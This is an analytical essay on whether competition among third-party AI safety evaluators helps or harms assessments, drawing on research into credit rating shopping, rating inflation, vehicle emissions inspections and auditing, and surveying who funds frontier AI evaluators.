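Suppose a model's true score is 60 on a 100-point safety scale. Evaluators score it honestly, with independent errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 10 points. A developer that hires one evaluator publishes a score of 60 on average, while a developer that hires five and accurately reports only the best score publishes about 72.

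Shopping biases pass-or-fail assessments in the same way. Suppose a second model is dangerous, and each honest evaluator independently has an 80% chance of failing it. With n evaluators, the chance that at least one passes it is 1 − 0.8ⁿ.

| Evaluators tried | Best score overstates by (s = standard deviation of errors) | Average best score for the 60-point model | Chance that at least one passes the dangerous model |
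|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 60 | 20% |
| 2 | 0.56s | 66 | 36% |
| 3 | 0.85s | 68 | 49% |
| 5 | 1.16s | 72 | 67% |

Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, used this effect to explain why inflated ratings became a major concern only in the 2000s, when issuers had already been paying for their own ratings for some thirty years. They argue that the products had become harder to rate.

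In one model of credit ratings, an issuer can buy one or two private ratings, each of them right on average, and then publish both, one or neither. Hiding the lower rating makes the product look better, while publishing both makes investors more certain about it, and cautious investors pay more for that certainty. When a product is simple, the ratings nearly agree, so the issuer gains little from choosing between them and may not even pay for a second. When a product is complex enough, the ratings differ so much that the issuer profits by buying two and hiding the lower one if they are far apart. Complex products became far more common between 2000 and 2006. Issues of one type, which repackaged other bundles of debt, grew from under $10 billion to nearly $200 billion over that period.

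Noisier ratings don't always mislead investors more, because investors give them less weight. Suppose models' true safety scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, and readers know how noisy evaluators are but not that the developer published the better of two scores.

| Standard deviation of evaluators' errors | Best of two overstates by | Weight readers give the score | Readers' estimate is too high by |
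|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1.1 points | 96% | 1.1 points |
| 10 points | 5.6 points | 50% | 2.8 points |
| 50 points | 28.2 points | 4% | 1.1 points |

Readers are misled most when evaluators' errors are about as large as the real differences between models. If the errors are much larger, ratings barely affect the price and issuers stop buying them. In Skreta and Veldkamp's numerical example, issuers stop when the errors are nearly three times as large as the real differences between products.

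An issuer that plans to shop for ratings may also prefer a more complex product, because honest raters will disagree about it more. An AI developer could similarly ask evaluators a vague question, since honest answers to "is this model safe to release?" will probably differ more than honest answers to "can it complete this task within this budget?"

Skreta and Veldkamp conclude that adding rating agencies either increases the bias or leaves it unchanged, since an issuer doesn't have to approach the new ones. They add that competition may lower the price of a rating, which would encourage issuers to try more agencies. Suppose a favourable report on the dangerous model is worth $3 million to its developer, and one evaluator has already failed the model. Another assessment has a 20% chance of passing it, so trying again is worth $600,000 to the developer. If each assessment costs $700,000 in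 fees and delay, the developer stops. If each costs $500,000, the developer keeps trying until an evaluator passes the model or there are none left. Lower costs can therefore lead more developers to publish a result, but they also encourage developers to replace bad results.

### When evaluators make the same mistakes

Evaluators who use the same public tests, or have the same limited access to a model, tend to make the same errors. Their scores then differ less, so the developer gains less by choosing the best one. If evaluators' errors have correlation r, the overstatement is multiplied by √(1 − r). The best of five scores is too high by 1.16s when errors are uncorrelated, by 0.82s when r is 0.5, and by 0.37s when r is 0.9.

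For the dangerous model, suppose that half the time all five evaluators reach the same result because they share a method, and otherwise their results are independent. Each evaluator still has an 80% chance of failing the model.

| Five evaluators test the dangerous model | Independent results | Same result half the time |
|---|---|---|
| At least one passes it | 67% | 44% |
| All five pass it | 0.03% | 10% |

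When evaluators share the same mistakes, shopping between them is less effective, but it is also much more likely that they all miss the danger. Evaluators who work independently are better for readers who see all five reports, but worse for readers who see only the one the developer picks, because the developer has more varied results to pick from. Licensing evaluators with different methods could therefore help readers a great deal if developers have to publish every result, but could make shopping easier if they don't.

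In a summary of their research for CEPR, a network of economists, Skreta and Veldkamp use similar reasoning to ask whether the inflated ratings before the financial crisis of 2007–09 could have been an honest mistake. Complexity alone would have made some ratings too high and others too low. Honest errors could have raised ratings across the market only if many raters made the same mistake, such as underestimating how often mortgages in different places would default together. Publishing every rating would not have corrected that mistake.

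### Can readers correct for shopping?

Investors in Skreta and Veldkamp's model take every published rating at face value. Skreta and Veldkamp defend this assumption by supposing that investors hadn't noticed how complex products had become and were relying on a track record built mostly on simple ones. That explanation fits awkwardly with the model, in which the same investors correctly give less weight to noisier ratings. Investors who noticed that raters often disagree might also wonder whether the issuer is choosing between them.

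Readers can correct a published score for shopping if they know how many evaluators the developer approached. If the score is 72 and errors have a standard deviation of 10 points, a reasonable estimate of the true score is 72 if the developer approached one evaluator, 60 if it published the highest of five scores, and 57 if it published the highest of ten. When only one evaluator is in business, readers know that the developer can't have tried a rival, but when there are ten, any of these estimates could be the right one. Competition can therefore make a report harder to interpret even if every evaluator is honest and the developer approached only one.

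Sangiorgi and Spatt (2015), in *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias*, study investors who fully understand ratings shopping. If these investors can see which raters the issuer approached, unravelling occurs and issuers publish every rating they buy. Otherwise, issuers can hide bad ratings.

A numerical example shows why an issuer finds it hard to stop at one rating. Suppose a product sells for $100 with one good rating, $130 with two, and $55 with one good and one bad. The issuer has one good rating and a 60% chance that another would also be good. If it had to publish both, the average price would be

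0.6 × 130 + 0.4 × 55 = $100

which is what it already gets, so a second rating isn't worth buying. If it can hide a bad result, the average price is

0.6 × 130 + 0.4 × 100 = $118

and it will pay up to $18 for another rating. Investors who expect this will pay less than $100 for a product with a single good rating. If they pay $90, the second rating becomes worth $24, and an issuer that wanted only one has more reason to buy another. Even two good published ratings may therefore be the result of shopping, since the issuer may have bought the second only because it could have hidden a bad one.

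Rational investors in this model are right on average but can still be wrong about a particular product. The same would be true of people who judge AI models rationally. Suppose 200 of 1,000 AI models are dangerous, evaluators fail 80% of the dangerous ones and none of the safe ones, and half the developers whose models fail try one more evaluator.

| Models with a published pass | Number | Dangerous | Danger that informed readers expect |
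|---|---|---|---|
| Passed by the first evaluator | 840 | 40 (5%) | 6.5% |
| Passed by the second after failing the first | 16 | 16 (100%) | 6.5% |

Readers who know how common shopping is will correctly expect 6.5% of these models to be dangerous. But they can't tell the 16 models that failed at first from the other 840, so they apply that figure to every model, although it is slightly too high for the 840 and far too low for the 16. In Sangiorgi and Spatt's model, this kind of confusion leads investors to fund projects that the issuer already has reason to think will lose money.

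Raters have little reason to clear up the confusion. In Sangiorgi and Spatt's model, secrecy can persist when each rater chooses whether to reveal who hired it, because issuers pay more for a rating they can hide. Full openness can break down if one rater finds it profitable to charge more for secrecy. An AI evaluator could similarly attract clients by promising not to reveal that they had approached it.

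### When the evaluator softens its own report

Unlike the evaluators discussed so far, the raters in *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) can lie. A rater studies a product that is equally likely to be good or bad, and gets information that is usually right. It then shows the issuer a proposed rating, and the issuer pays only if it wants the rating published. No issuer pays for a bad rating, so a rater earns its fee only from good ones.

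A rater that has received bad news can report it and earn nothing, or call the product good and collect the fee. If it lies and the product defaults, investors find out and ignore its ratings from then on. So it lies when the fee is larger than the loss it expects:

fee > e × p × R

The expected loss is e × p × R, where e is the chance that the bad news is correct, p is the chance that a bad product defaults, and R is the future profit the rater's reputation is worth. If e is 90%, p is 20% and R is $10 million, the expected loss is $1.8 million.

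The fee that a lying rater can charge depends on how many investors are trusting, meaning they take ratings at face value. The others are sophisticated and learn nothing from a rater that calls everything good. Suppose the issuer could sell its product for $3 million without a rating, and for $8 million with a good rating if every investor were trusting. If only half are trusting, a good rating brings in $4 million, so the rater can charge at most $1 million and earns more by being honest. If three-quarters are trusting, a good rating brings in $6 million, so the rater can charge up to $3 million and earns more by lying.

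Bolton and colleagues expect more lying in a boom, when more investors are trusting and fewer products default. If p falls to 10%, the expected loss is $0.9 million, and the rater lies even if only half the investors are trusting. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro, in *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, also treat the value of a reputation as rising and falling with the economy.

Reputation probably deters AI evaluators less than it deters raters in this model, where investors can always tell after a default whether the rater lied. Bolton and colleagues call that assumption somewhat extreme. If only one lie in ten were detected, the expected loss of $1.8 million would fall to $180,000. The model also predicts that raters inflate ratings more for clients that bring them more business. This is worrying for AI because an evaluator may depend on a few large developers.

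#### Why two raters can be worse than one

When Bolton and colleagues calculate the value of reputation inside the model, over two periods, two raters lie under exactly the same conditions as one. A second good rating adds less than the first, so each rater can charge less when there are two. Each then has less to gain from lying but also less future profit to lose, and these effects cancel out.

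Two honest raters still leave the market less informed than one would, even though it pays for both ratings, because the issuer can shop for the better one. Suppose each rater is right 90% of the time. A single rater calls a bad product good 10% of the time. With two raters whose errors are independent, the chance that at least one calls it good is 19%, and the issuer publishes only the good rating. Trusting investors then overpay. The issuer may also set a price so high that sophisticated investors stay away, even when the product would have been worth buying at a lower price.

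This result holds only if enough investors are trusting to make shopping profitable, and it arises because issuers can hide ratings, not because there are two raters. If issuers had to buy and publish both ratings, two raters would be better than one. Even with shopping, two honest raters are better than a single rater that calls everything good. But two raters will be honest only if few investors are trusting, since otherwise lying would be too profitable.

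### How reputation weakens when raters share the market

*Credit Rating and Competition* (Camanho, Deb and Liu, 2010) isolates catering by letting each issuer approach only one rater. Some raters are always honest, while others lie when lying is profitable. Nobody else knows which kind a rater is, so its reputation is the probability that others assign to its being honest. A better reputation brings a rater more business, because its ratings can persuade investors to fund costlier projects.

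The next table applies their formulas to a rater that sees a bad project. In this example, half of all projects are good, good projects fail 30% of the time, bad projects always fail, and people expect a dishonest rater to approve half of the bad ones.

| Reputation before | After refusing the project | After approving it and seeing it fail |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 4% |
| 50% | 67% | 27% |
| 95% | 97% | 88% |

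A rater with a middling reputation has the most to lose by lying. A rater with a poor reputation has little to lose, and so does one with an excellent reputation, because people attribute the failure of something it rated well to bad luck. A dishonest monopolist therefore lies most when its reputation is very poor or very good. This is a reason not to rely too heavily on an evaluator's good reputation, even when it is a respected AI evaluator with no rivals.

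A rival gives a rater a reason to be honest, because the more trusted of the two wins more business. But the rival also takes some of the future business that makes a good reputation worth protecting. In Camanho and colleagues' calculations, the second effect is usually stronger. Averaged over all the reputations a rival might have, a dishonest rater lies more often than it would as a monopolist.

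The exception is a rival with a poor reputation, which takes little business and may make the established rater slightly more honest. But some issuers will use the rival, so its entry doesn't necessarily help investors. In the 2022 published version of their paper, Camanho and colleagues report that a new rater reduces welfare if its reputation is low and increases welfare if its reputation is high. A licensing system for AI evaluators could attract both kinds, but a firm with no record would probably start with a reputation closer to the low end.

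The results come from numerical calculations that compare one rater with two, so they don't show what would happen with five. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) fits these results. It found that ratings became less accurate as a third large agency gained market share, though shopping could produce the same pattern.

Other lines of business also affect how much a rater has to lose. *Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) finds that reputation keeps a rater honest only if a large enough share of its income comes from sources other than rating complex products. When complex products are its main source of income, a rater whose reputation is good enough always inflates its ratings. By this reasoning, a security company that occasionally tests AI models would have more reason to be honest about them than a company that does nothing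 else, because it could lose its other clients in a scandal. This assumes that those clients would hear about the scandal and care.

### When a rival makes a good name worth more

The case for competition is strongest when evaluators have similar reputations. Suppose ten developers need an assessment and there are two evaluators. Four developers need the more trusted one because their customers won't accept the other, and the remaining six split evenly between the two. The leader gets seven clients and its rival gets three. If one scandal would reverse their positions, the leader stands to lose four of its seven clients. A monopolist might lose only one client in ten after the same scandal, because the others have nowhere else to go. Camanho and colleagues also find that competition disciplines raters most when their reputations are close.

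Competition can also inform readers without making any evaluator more honest. *Certifier Competition and Product Quality* (Bizzotto, 2013) models a market in which dishonest raters take bribes for good ratings, issuers hire every available rater, and buyers are fully rational. If each of two raters independently approves half of the bad products it sees, both approve only a quarter of them. When they disagree, the bad rating makes buyers doubt the good one. Bizzotto finds that two raters can be more informative than one when raters care little about the future, because a single rater would often lie with nobody to contradict it. When raters care a lot about the future, one is better, since a monopolist gains more from protecting its reputation.

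In Bizzotto's example of a market with weak reputations, issuers release many new products before anyone learns whether the early ratings were right. Frontier AI may be similar, because developers often release new models within months and a missed danger may take longer to appear. But buyers in Bizzotto's model treat a missing rating as a bad one, so an issuer gains nothing by hiding a rating. Readers of a system card can't treat a missing evaluation this way unless they know which evaluators the developer hired.

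Concern for their reputation can also make evaluators too cautious about disagreeing with prevailing opinion. Bizzotto describes earlier work by Beatriz Mariano in which raters try to look expert by ignoring their own information and repeating what the public already believes. Competition makes this worse. An AI evaluator that found a danger in a model everyone thought safe might doubt its own result for the same reason, and so might a second evaluator.

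Cole and Cooley, in *Rating Agencies*, are more optimistic about reputation. In their model, reputation is enough to keep ratings sound, even when issuers pay for them. But some distortion always remains, because whoever buys a rating can choose not to reveal it.

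## What happened when credit rating agencies and vehicle inspectors competed?

Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) long dominated the rating of American corporate bonds. A third agency, Fitch, had existed since 1913 but stayed small until new managers recapitalised it in 1989. It then grew quickly, partly by buying rivals. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Bond issuers paid for their own ratings throughout, and later defaults showed which ratings had been too generous. Fitch's growth is therefore one of the best available tests of how a new competitor affects assessors paid by the companies they assess.

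Becker and Milbourn studied how Moody's and S&P responded to competition from Fitch, using about 1.1 million bond ratings from 1995 to 2006. They measured competition by Fitch's share of bond ratings in each industry each year. That share grew much faster in some industries than others. Between the first and second halves of the period, it rose from 17% to 42% in real estate, but only from 12% to 15% in air, water and road transport and pipelines. If competition affects ratings, Moody's and S&P should have changed their behaviour more in real estate than in transport.

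Becker and Milbourn found that ratings rose where Fitch grew. When Fitch's share was 14 percentage points higher (one standard deviation), S&P's ratings of companies were 0.19 steps higher on average, equivalent to one company in five moving up a step, for example from A− to A. When they compared each company with itself over time and controlled for its accounts, the effect shrank to about one company in nine. For individual bonds, it was about one bond in 17.

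Ratings also became less closely linked to bond yields. Investors demand a higher yield, or annual return, from a bond they think is risky, so if ratings are informative, lower-rated bonds should have higher yields. This link was about a third weaker in industries and years where Fitch's share was high (the 75th percentile) than in those where it was low (the 25th).

The largest effect was on the prediction of defaults. Bonds rated BBB− or better are investment grade, and some institutions are allowed to hold only these. Bonds with lower ratings are speculative grade. The table shows the default rates that Becker and Milbourn's estimates imply.

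| Fitch's share of ratings | Speculative-grade companies that default within three years | Investment-grade companies that default within three years | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | About 2.4% | About 0.3% | 7.7 |
| 31% | About 1.0% | About 0.5% | 2.2 |

The fall in the ratio from 7.7 to 2.2 comes from a comparison that doesn't control for the year. Fitch's share was highest in the later years, so part of the fall could be because fewer risky companies failed then. With controls for year, industry and company accounts, ratings still lost almost two-thirds of their power to predict default. When Becker and Milbourn then allowed the predictive power of ratings to vary by year and industry, the estimated effect halved and was only weakly significant, in a sample with fewer than 200 defaults.

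Shopping probably doesn't explain these results, because Moody's and S&P rate essentially every taxable corporate bond sold publicly in the United States, even if the issuer refuses to pay. A company therefore can't hide a low rating that either agency gives it. Becker and Milbourn think competition reduced the future profits from a good reputation, so the two agencies had less reason to protect theirs. Camanho and colleagues found that this effect was the stronger one in their model.

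### Did Fitch's growth cause the decline?

Fitch didn't enter industries at random, so something else may have raised both its share and the ratings. Becker and Milbourn ruled out several possibilities. Fitch's share didn't follow borrowing or profits in an industry, and company accounts predicted default just as well where Fitch had a large share, so Fitch wasn't simply growing where companies were hard to judge. It also tended to rate bonds that the other two agencies had rated low, which would have hidden an increase in ratings rather than created one.

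Their method also controls for permanent differences between industries and for anything that affected every industry in the same year, but not for changes peculiar to one industry. If real estate companies became safer in ways their accounts didn't show, just as Fitch was winning business there, their higher ratings would look like an effect of competition.

Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, used the same measure of competition but controlled for unobserved industry effects that might drive both Fitch's share and ratings. They found no relation between the two and concluded that competition doesn't inflate ratings. According to a later review in *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?* (Vu, Alsakka and ap Gwilym, 2021), the original effect disappeared when Bae and colleagues made this correction and excluded regulated firms.

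Leaving out regulated firms matters because of how Becker and Milbourn tried to establish cause. They predicted Fitch's market share in each industry by drawing a straight line from its 1995 share to 35.5% in 2006, then used the prediction in place of the actual share. Events after 1995 couldn't have influenced the prediction. But the line is steep where Fitch started small and nearly flat where it started large, so the method mostly compares the trends in those two groups of industries. Fitch started large in finance and utilities, which are heavily regulated. If utilities' ratings had drifted down for unrelated reasons, other industries' ratings would have risen relative to them, and Becker and Milbourn would have wrongly attributed that rise to Fitch's growth.

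Bae and colleagues' design is more convincing as evidence about the level of ratings because it addresses the most obvious weakness in Becker and Milbourn's approach, which relied on about two dozen industries, each with its own history.

Becker and Milbourn also compared companies in the same industry and year. When Fitch's market share was one standard deviation higher, the ratings of companies with above-median debt rose about 0.2 steps more than those of the rest. This result is harder to dismiss because a change that affected a whole industry would have raised both groups' ratings. Companies with large debts have the most to gain from a good rating, so the result is consistent with agencies catering to them, although something else may have helped indebted companies in the industries where Fitch grew.

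Bae and colleagues' result also concerns how high ratings were, and ratings can become less informative without rising on average. I conclude that Fitch's growth didn't noticeably improve the ratings of American companies and may have made them worse.

### Other entrants, and one exit

The US Securities and Exchange Commission recognised the Japan Credit Rating Agency in 2007, after a 2006 law opened up the American system of officially recognised rating agencies. *Market Power and Credit Rating Standards* (Hung, Kraft and colleagues, 2019) found that Moody's and S&P then lost market share in Japan, and that their ratings of Japanese companies became more generous compared with their ratings of companies elsewhere in the Asia-Pacific region. The global agencies' treatment of Japanese companies hadn't prompted the recognition, so this is better evidence of cause than Fitch's uneven growth.

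More generous ratings aren't necessarily less accurate, though. Hung and colleagues also studied 27 developed markets from 1994 to 2016 and found that ratings tended to fall after the global agencies gained market share. Over the whole period, ratings of comparable American companies fell by 2.6 steps while default rates declined. The dominant agencies may therefore have become too harsh. If so, a rival that made them more generous could have made them more accurate.

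The effect of competition on governments' credit ratings depended on the rival. Vu and colleagues studied 132 countries between 2000 and 2016. When Fitch's share of a region's ratings rose by one standard deviation, Moody's ratings were 1.6 steps higher on average and S&P's were 1 step higher. The effect was stronger for ratings that the governments had requested and paid for. But all three agencies became stricter as a fourth, DBRS, expanded, even though DBRS was small and its ratings were about 0.3 steps more generous than theirs.

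Vu and colleagues argue that the two leading agencies matched Fitch's leniency because they saw it as a credible competitor for clients, but could answer DBRS by showing that their own ratings were more trustworthy. Similarly, in Camanho and colleagues' model, a rival with a poor reputation can make an established rater slightly more honest. The link between competition and generous ratings also weakened after regulators in Europe and the United States began tightening their rules in 2010.

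The best evidence that a new rater can help comes from insurance. A.M. Best was the only agency rating insurers until S&P entered the market. Neil Doherty, Anastasia Kartasheva and Richard Phillips found that ratings were more informative with two agencies than with one. Becker and Milbourn point out that this conclusion depends on a particular model of what each insurer's rating should have been. Vu and colleagues describe S&P as investing in the quality of its ratings to win business. This resembles Lizzeri's model, in which competition from a rival makes raters disclose more information.

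The insurance market went from one rating agency to two, and the corporate bond market from two to three. Two markets aren't enough to show that a second assessor helps and a third does harm. S&P also entered the insurance market with an established reputation, which most new AI evaluators would not have.

#### When a regulator removes a rater

In April 2021, India's market regulator, SEBI, recommended that Brickwork, one of seven licensed rating agencies, lose its licence because the agency had failed to follow proper procedures and had given sales duties to people on its rating committees. Brickwork's market share fell from 11% to 1% by October 2022, when SEBI ordered it to close.

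Mahapatro (2024), in *Regulating the Credit Ratings Market*, compared companies in industries where Brickwork had been strong with companies in industries where it had been weak. In the first group, about one company in five dropped by a step. The agencies also made different mistakes:

- Missed defaults, in which a company with an investment-grade rating defaulted within a year, fell by 16%.
- False warnings, in which an agency downgraded a company to speculative grade and no default followed within a year, rose by 168%, from a base of about 2%.

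Mahapatro tried to separate two possible causes of the stricter ratings, the loss of a competitor and the threat of punishment, and concluded that the agencies were reacting to the threat. That would mean the episode isn't evidence that less competition makes raters stricter. Even the largest agencies became more cautious. Brickwork's exit wasn't final, since Mondaq (2023) reports that a new SEBI order in September 2023 effectively replaced the cancellation.

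The episode is better evidence about licensing than about competition. When a regulator can close an evaluator, the evaluator may miss fewer dangers but raise many more false alarms. That tradeoff could be good for AI if a false alarm delays a developer by a few weeks and a missed danger does far greater harm to other people. It was less attractive for the Indian companies, whose borrowing costs rose by a quarter.

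### Products that are hard to rate

Agencies can rate an ordinary company from its public accounts, but they can't do this for structured products, which bundle mortgages or other debts. As Becker and Milbourn explain, the issuer of a structured product can avoid a rating by withholding information from the agency. Shopping for a favorable rating is therefore much easier than with corporate bonds.

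Vu and colleagues review several studies of how competition affected these ratings:

- Andrew Cohen and Mark Manuszak found that Moody's and S&P inflated ratings in response to Fitch. The effect was stronger while Fitch was still small, and later faded.
- Sean Flynn and Andra Ghent found that both the large agencies and a smaller entrant, DBRS, loosened their standards to attract business.
- John Griffin and colleagues found that Moody's and S&P adjusted their ratings deliberately when they faced competition, which makes honest disagreement a less likely explanation.
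- Stefan Morkoetter and colleagues found that competing agencies did more work to produce information, though some of their results also pointed to inflation.

The last finding shows that an agency can do more research and still soften its conclusions. An AI evaluator facing new rivals might likewise run more tests and write a longer report, but describe the worst result more gently.

The working paper *What Happens When Ratings Shopping is Visible* studies a rule in India that lets the public learn about ratings that companies didn't accept. The Indian School of Business's *Did More Disclosure Make India's Credit Ratings Less Reliable?* reports that companies responded to a disclosure rule from SEBI, India's securities regulator, by turning to more lenient agencies. A company that can no longer hide a bad rating has more reason to go to an agency that won't give it one. Disclosure may therefore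 reduce shopping among honest ratings while increasing the demand for catering.

### Emissions tests and the motorist who wants a pass

In New York State, motorists choose and pay the garage that tests their car's emissions. They want the car to pass, but if the garage passes a dirty car, other people breathe the pollution. The state fixes the price of a test at about $27 in the New York City area and $11 elsewhere. Garages have more to gain from keeping a customer's repair business, which can be worth thousands of dollars a year, than from the test fee.

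*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28,001,355 vehicle tests at 11,423 stations from 2007 to 2010. It counted each station's rivals within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks, and found that nearly half the stations had none. For cars of the same model, age and mileage in the same area, each additional rival raised the chance of a pass by about 0.09 percentage points.

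93% of cars passed inspection, so only about 7,000 of every 100,000 failed. One more rival near a station would turn about 90 of those failures into passes. The first rival had roughly three times the average effect, and pass rates kept rising until a station had about six rivals.

Stations close together might differ from isolated ones in other ways, such as having better mechanics. The next table shows why Bennett and colleagues think the extra passes came from cheating.

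| Group | Change in the chance of a pass for each additional rival |
|---|---|
| Cars from 1996 to 2000 | +0.25 percentage points |
| Cars from 2001 onwards | About 0 |
| Ordinary cars | +0.11 points |
| Luxury cars | No significant change |
| Established stations | +0.07 points |
| Stations open for a year or less | +0.29 points |

The difference between older and newer cars is the most persuasive evidence that competition encouraged cheating. A mechanic can hide a fault by clearing the codes stored in a car's computer. This also resets several indicators, which the car sets again only after it has been driven for a while. The test allows two unset indicators in cars from 2000 or earlier but only one in newer cars, so the trick works much better on the older ones. Competition raised the pass rate only for the older cars. If garages with nearby rivals had simply been better at repairs, the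 pass rate for newer cars should have risen too.

Luxury cars fit the same explanation. Their owners were less likely to switch stations when others were nearby, so stations had less reason to please them.

Another comparison is less convincing. Bennett and colleagues looked at 442 fleet stations, which test only the vehicles of their own organisation, such as a city government or a utility, and so don't compete for customers. Each additional station nearby was associated with a fall of about 0.8 points in the pass rate at these fleet stations, which competition can't explain. Fleet stations in dense areas probably differ from other fleet stations in some way the data doesn't capture.

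New stations responded about four times as strongly to rivals as established ones did, and Bennett and colleagues describe them as leading a race to the bottom. But with no rivals nearby, new stations were stricter, with a pass rate about one percentage point lower than that of established stations. By these estimates, a new station would become more lenient than an established one only with five or more rivals within two blocks, and only about 6% of all stations had that many.

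New York already licensed these stations, and in 2010 it carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. Competition still made stations more lenient. The fixed price may have contributed, since it prevented stations from winning customers by charging less, an option AI evaluators could have.

#### Why a garage wants to please

Vehicle inspectors in California lost business when they failed more cars. Thomas Hubbard's *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* (2001) found that motorists were 30% more likely to return to a station where their car had passed than to one where it had failed. In the long run, failing one more car a month cost a station about $98 a month in inspection revenue and $47 in profit. An earlier working paper, *Consumer Beliefs and Buyer and Seller Behavior in the Vehicle Inspection Market*, estimates that an independent garage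 that failed one more car a month lost 5.6 inspections a month. Garages lost this business even though no one published their failure rates.

Private stations failed about 20% of cars. Hubbard compared their results with roadside tests of similar cars by state officials, who had no customers to keep, and estimated that about 40% would have failed without the inspectors' help. Garages also had a reason to be strict, because a failed car often needs repairs, which the garage could sell, but the wish to keep customers was usually stronger. Inspectors didn't help newer cars pass at dealerships, where a warranty covered the repairs and the owner had less to lose from a failure.

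Hubbard's California work shows that motorists can get inspectors to serve their interests, even though they can't see exactly what an inspector does. Hubbard (1998) draws the same conclusion from individual transactions in *An Empirical Examination of Moral Hazard in the Vehicle Inspection Market*. Unlike Bennett and colleagues, Hubbard didn't study what happens when the number of stations changes. Customers' influence over experts would be good in most markets, but it defeats the purpose of an emissions test. Hubbard suggests, for example, that making it easier to switch providers could improve health care.

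By contrast, Rasch and Waibel (2015) found that more intense competition among German garages reduced overcharging. They used a field study by the German Automobile Association, which regularly checks how reliable garages are. Repairs and inspections belong to the same trade, and the car owner pays for both. In each case, competition gave owners more of what they wanted, which was an accurate diagnosis for a broken car, as in Wolinsky's model, and a pass for a polluting one.

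### Who pays, who relies on the result, and when mistakes surface

Companies apparently do succeed in shopping for better audit opinions. In 2000 Clive Lennox estimated what reports British companies would have received if they had made the opposite choice about whether to change auditors, and found that unfavourable reports would have been more common. Shopping had seemed ineffective in earlier research because companies received similar reports before and after changing auditors, but a company that gets the same report from a new auditor may have avoided a worse one. Lennox's study doesn't show whether having more auditors to choose from makes the problem worse.

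The table sorts the cases where researchers studied competition more directly. It includes stock analysts because Becker and Milbourn mention a 2010 study by Harrison Hong and Marcin Kacperczyk, which found that competition improved the analysts' work.

| What experts assess | Who pays | Who relies on the result | When mistakes surface | Effect of more competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken cars in Germany | Car owner | Car owner | Seldom, unless someone checks the garage | Less overcharging |
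| Company shares | Investors, indirectly | Investors | Soon, because forecasts are short-term | Better forecasts |
| Insurers | Insurer | Policyholders and others | Often years later | More informative ratings |
| US companies' bonds | Company | Investors and regulators | Often years later | Worse ratings or no change |
| Structured products | Issuer | Investors and regulators | Years later, sometimes many at once | Mostly more lenient ratings |
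| Cars' emissions | Car owner | The public | Seldom, apart from state audits | More undeserved passes |

Competition clearly helped where the people paying were also the people relying on the result. Insurers are the only favourable case in the table in which the assessed party paid. But these markets differ in several ways. Analysts, for example, are paid by investors and also find out quickly whether they were right, so we can't tell from their record which matters more.

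AI evaluation today most resembles the rating of structured products. The developer pays or at least chooses the evaluator, a few evaluators do most of the assessments, and the product is complicated enough for honest experts to disagree. Most importantly, a thorough assessment requires information that only the developer can provide. A corporate bond issuer can't stop Moody's from publishing a rating based on public accounts, but a developer can deny outsiders access to an unreleased model. The studies of structured products are therefore more relevant to AI than the better-known dispute about Fitch and corporate bonds, and most of them found that competition made ratings more lenient.

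At present, a developer gains from an assessment only if someone believes it, which gives the developer some reason to choose an evaluator with a good reputation. A New York motorist doesn't need anyone to believe the inspector, because a pass has the same legal value whether it comes from the strictest station in the state or the most lenient. If the law required AI developers to have a certificate, or rewarded them for having one, and treated certificates from all licensed evaluators the same, developers would have much less reason to pay for a strict evaluator, and the emissions tests would become the closer comparison.

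Some mistakes in AI evaluation also surface faster than others. If an evaluator reports that a model can't write a certain kind of attack code, others can test this within days of the model's release. Such a claim is closer to a stock analyst's short-term forecast, and a careless evaluator could soon lose its reputation. A claim that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe is more like a rating on a 20-year bond, because a mistake may take years to surface.

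## How far can AI developers shop between evaluators today?

AI developers do most of the testing that their system cards describe. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study for the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations. Outside organisations ran the other 166 or so, an average of about two per system card.

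There are few outside evaluators, and the same ones appear in many developers' model cards. Some receive money from developers they help to evaluate. Many also share funders, including foundations, companies and governments, more often than chance would explain. For example, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund support both METR and FAR.AI, a safety research organisation that describes its 2025 fundraising in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Organisations with the same donors can still disagree, but several might have to cut back at once if a large donor stopped giving.

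A count that starts from system cards can't detect shopping between evaluators. If a developer commissioned three evaluations and cited one, the count would include only the one cited. The count also relies on evaluators and funders to disclose their financial links, so it may miss some funding.

Outside evaluations also serve different purposes. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, describes some assessors who check a developer's tests and others who run their own. It also includes specialists who help when the developer's team is busy, which is closer to hiring contractors than to inviting scrutiny.

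Developers report much less testing of their own for social harms such as bias and loss of privacy. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* reviewed 186 of their release reports and 248 outside sources, and found the developers' reporting sparse and often superficial.

### Who pays the evaluators

Brundage and colleagues name four specialised private evaluators (METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular) and two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Their list isn't complete, but it gives an idea of the market's size. Many evaluators concentrate on particular risks, so a developer that wants a test of biological risk, for example, may have only one or two well-known options.

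METR relies mainly on donations and takes no money from AI companies. It now also refuses donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. In an earlier fundraising post, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wrote that employees other than senior decision-makers could donate as long as their gifts made up less than half of METR's funding. METR does accept large amounts of free model use from developers, which Barnes gave as one reason why METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

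AVERI, an auditing institute led by Miles Brundage, has a similar policy. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI took no compensation for its audit of Google DeepMind. AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives, but accepts credits for using six companies' models, including Google DeepMind's.

SecureBio, which tests whether models could help someone make a biological weapon, asks some companies to cover its costs and works for others without payment. It states in each public report which arrangement applied, and it never lets funding depend on the results.

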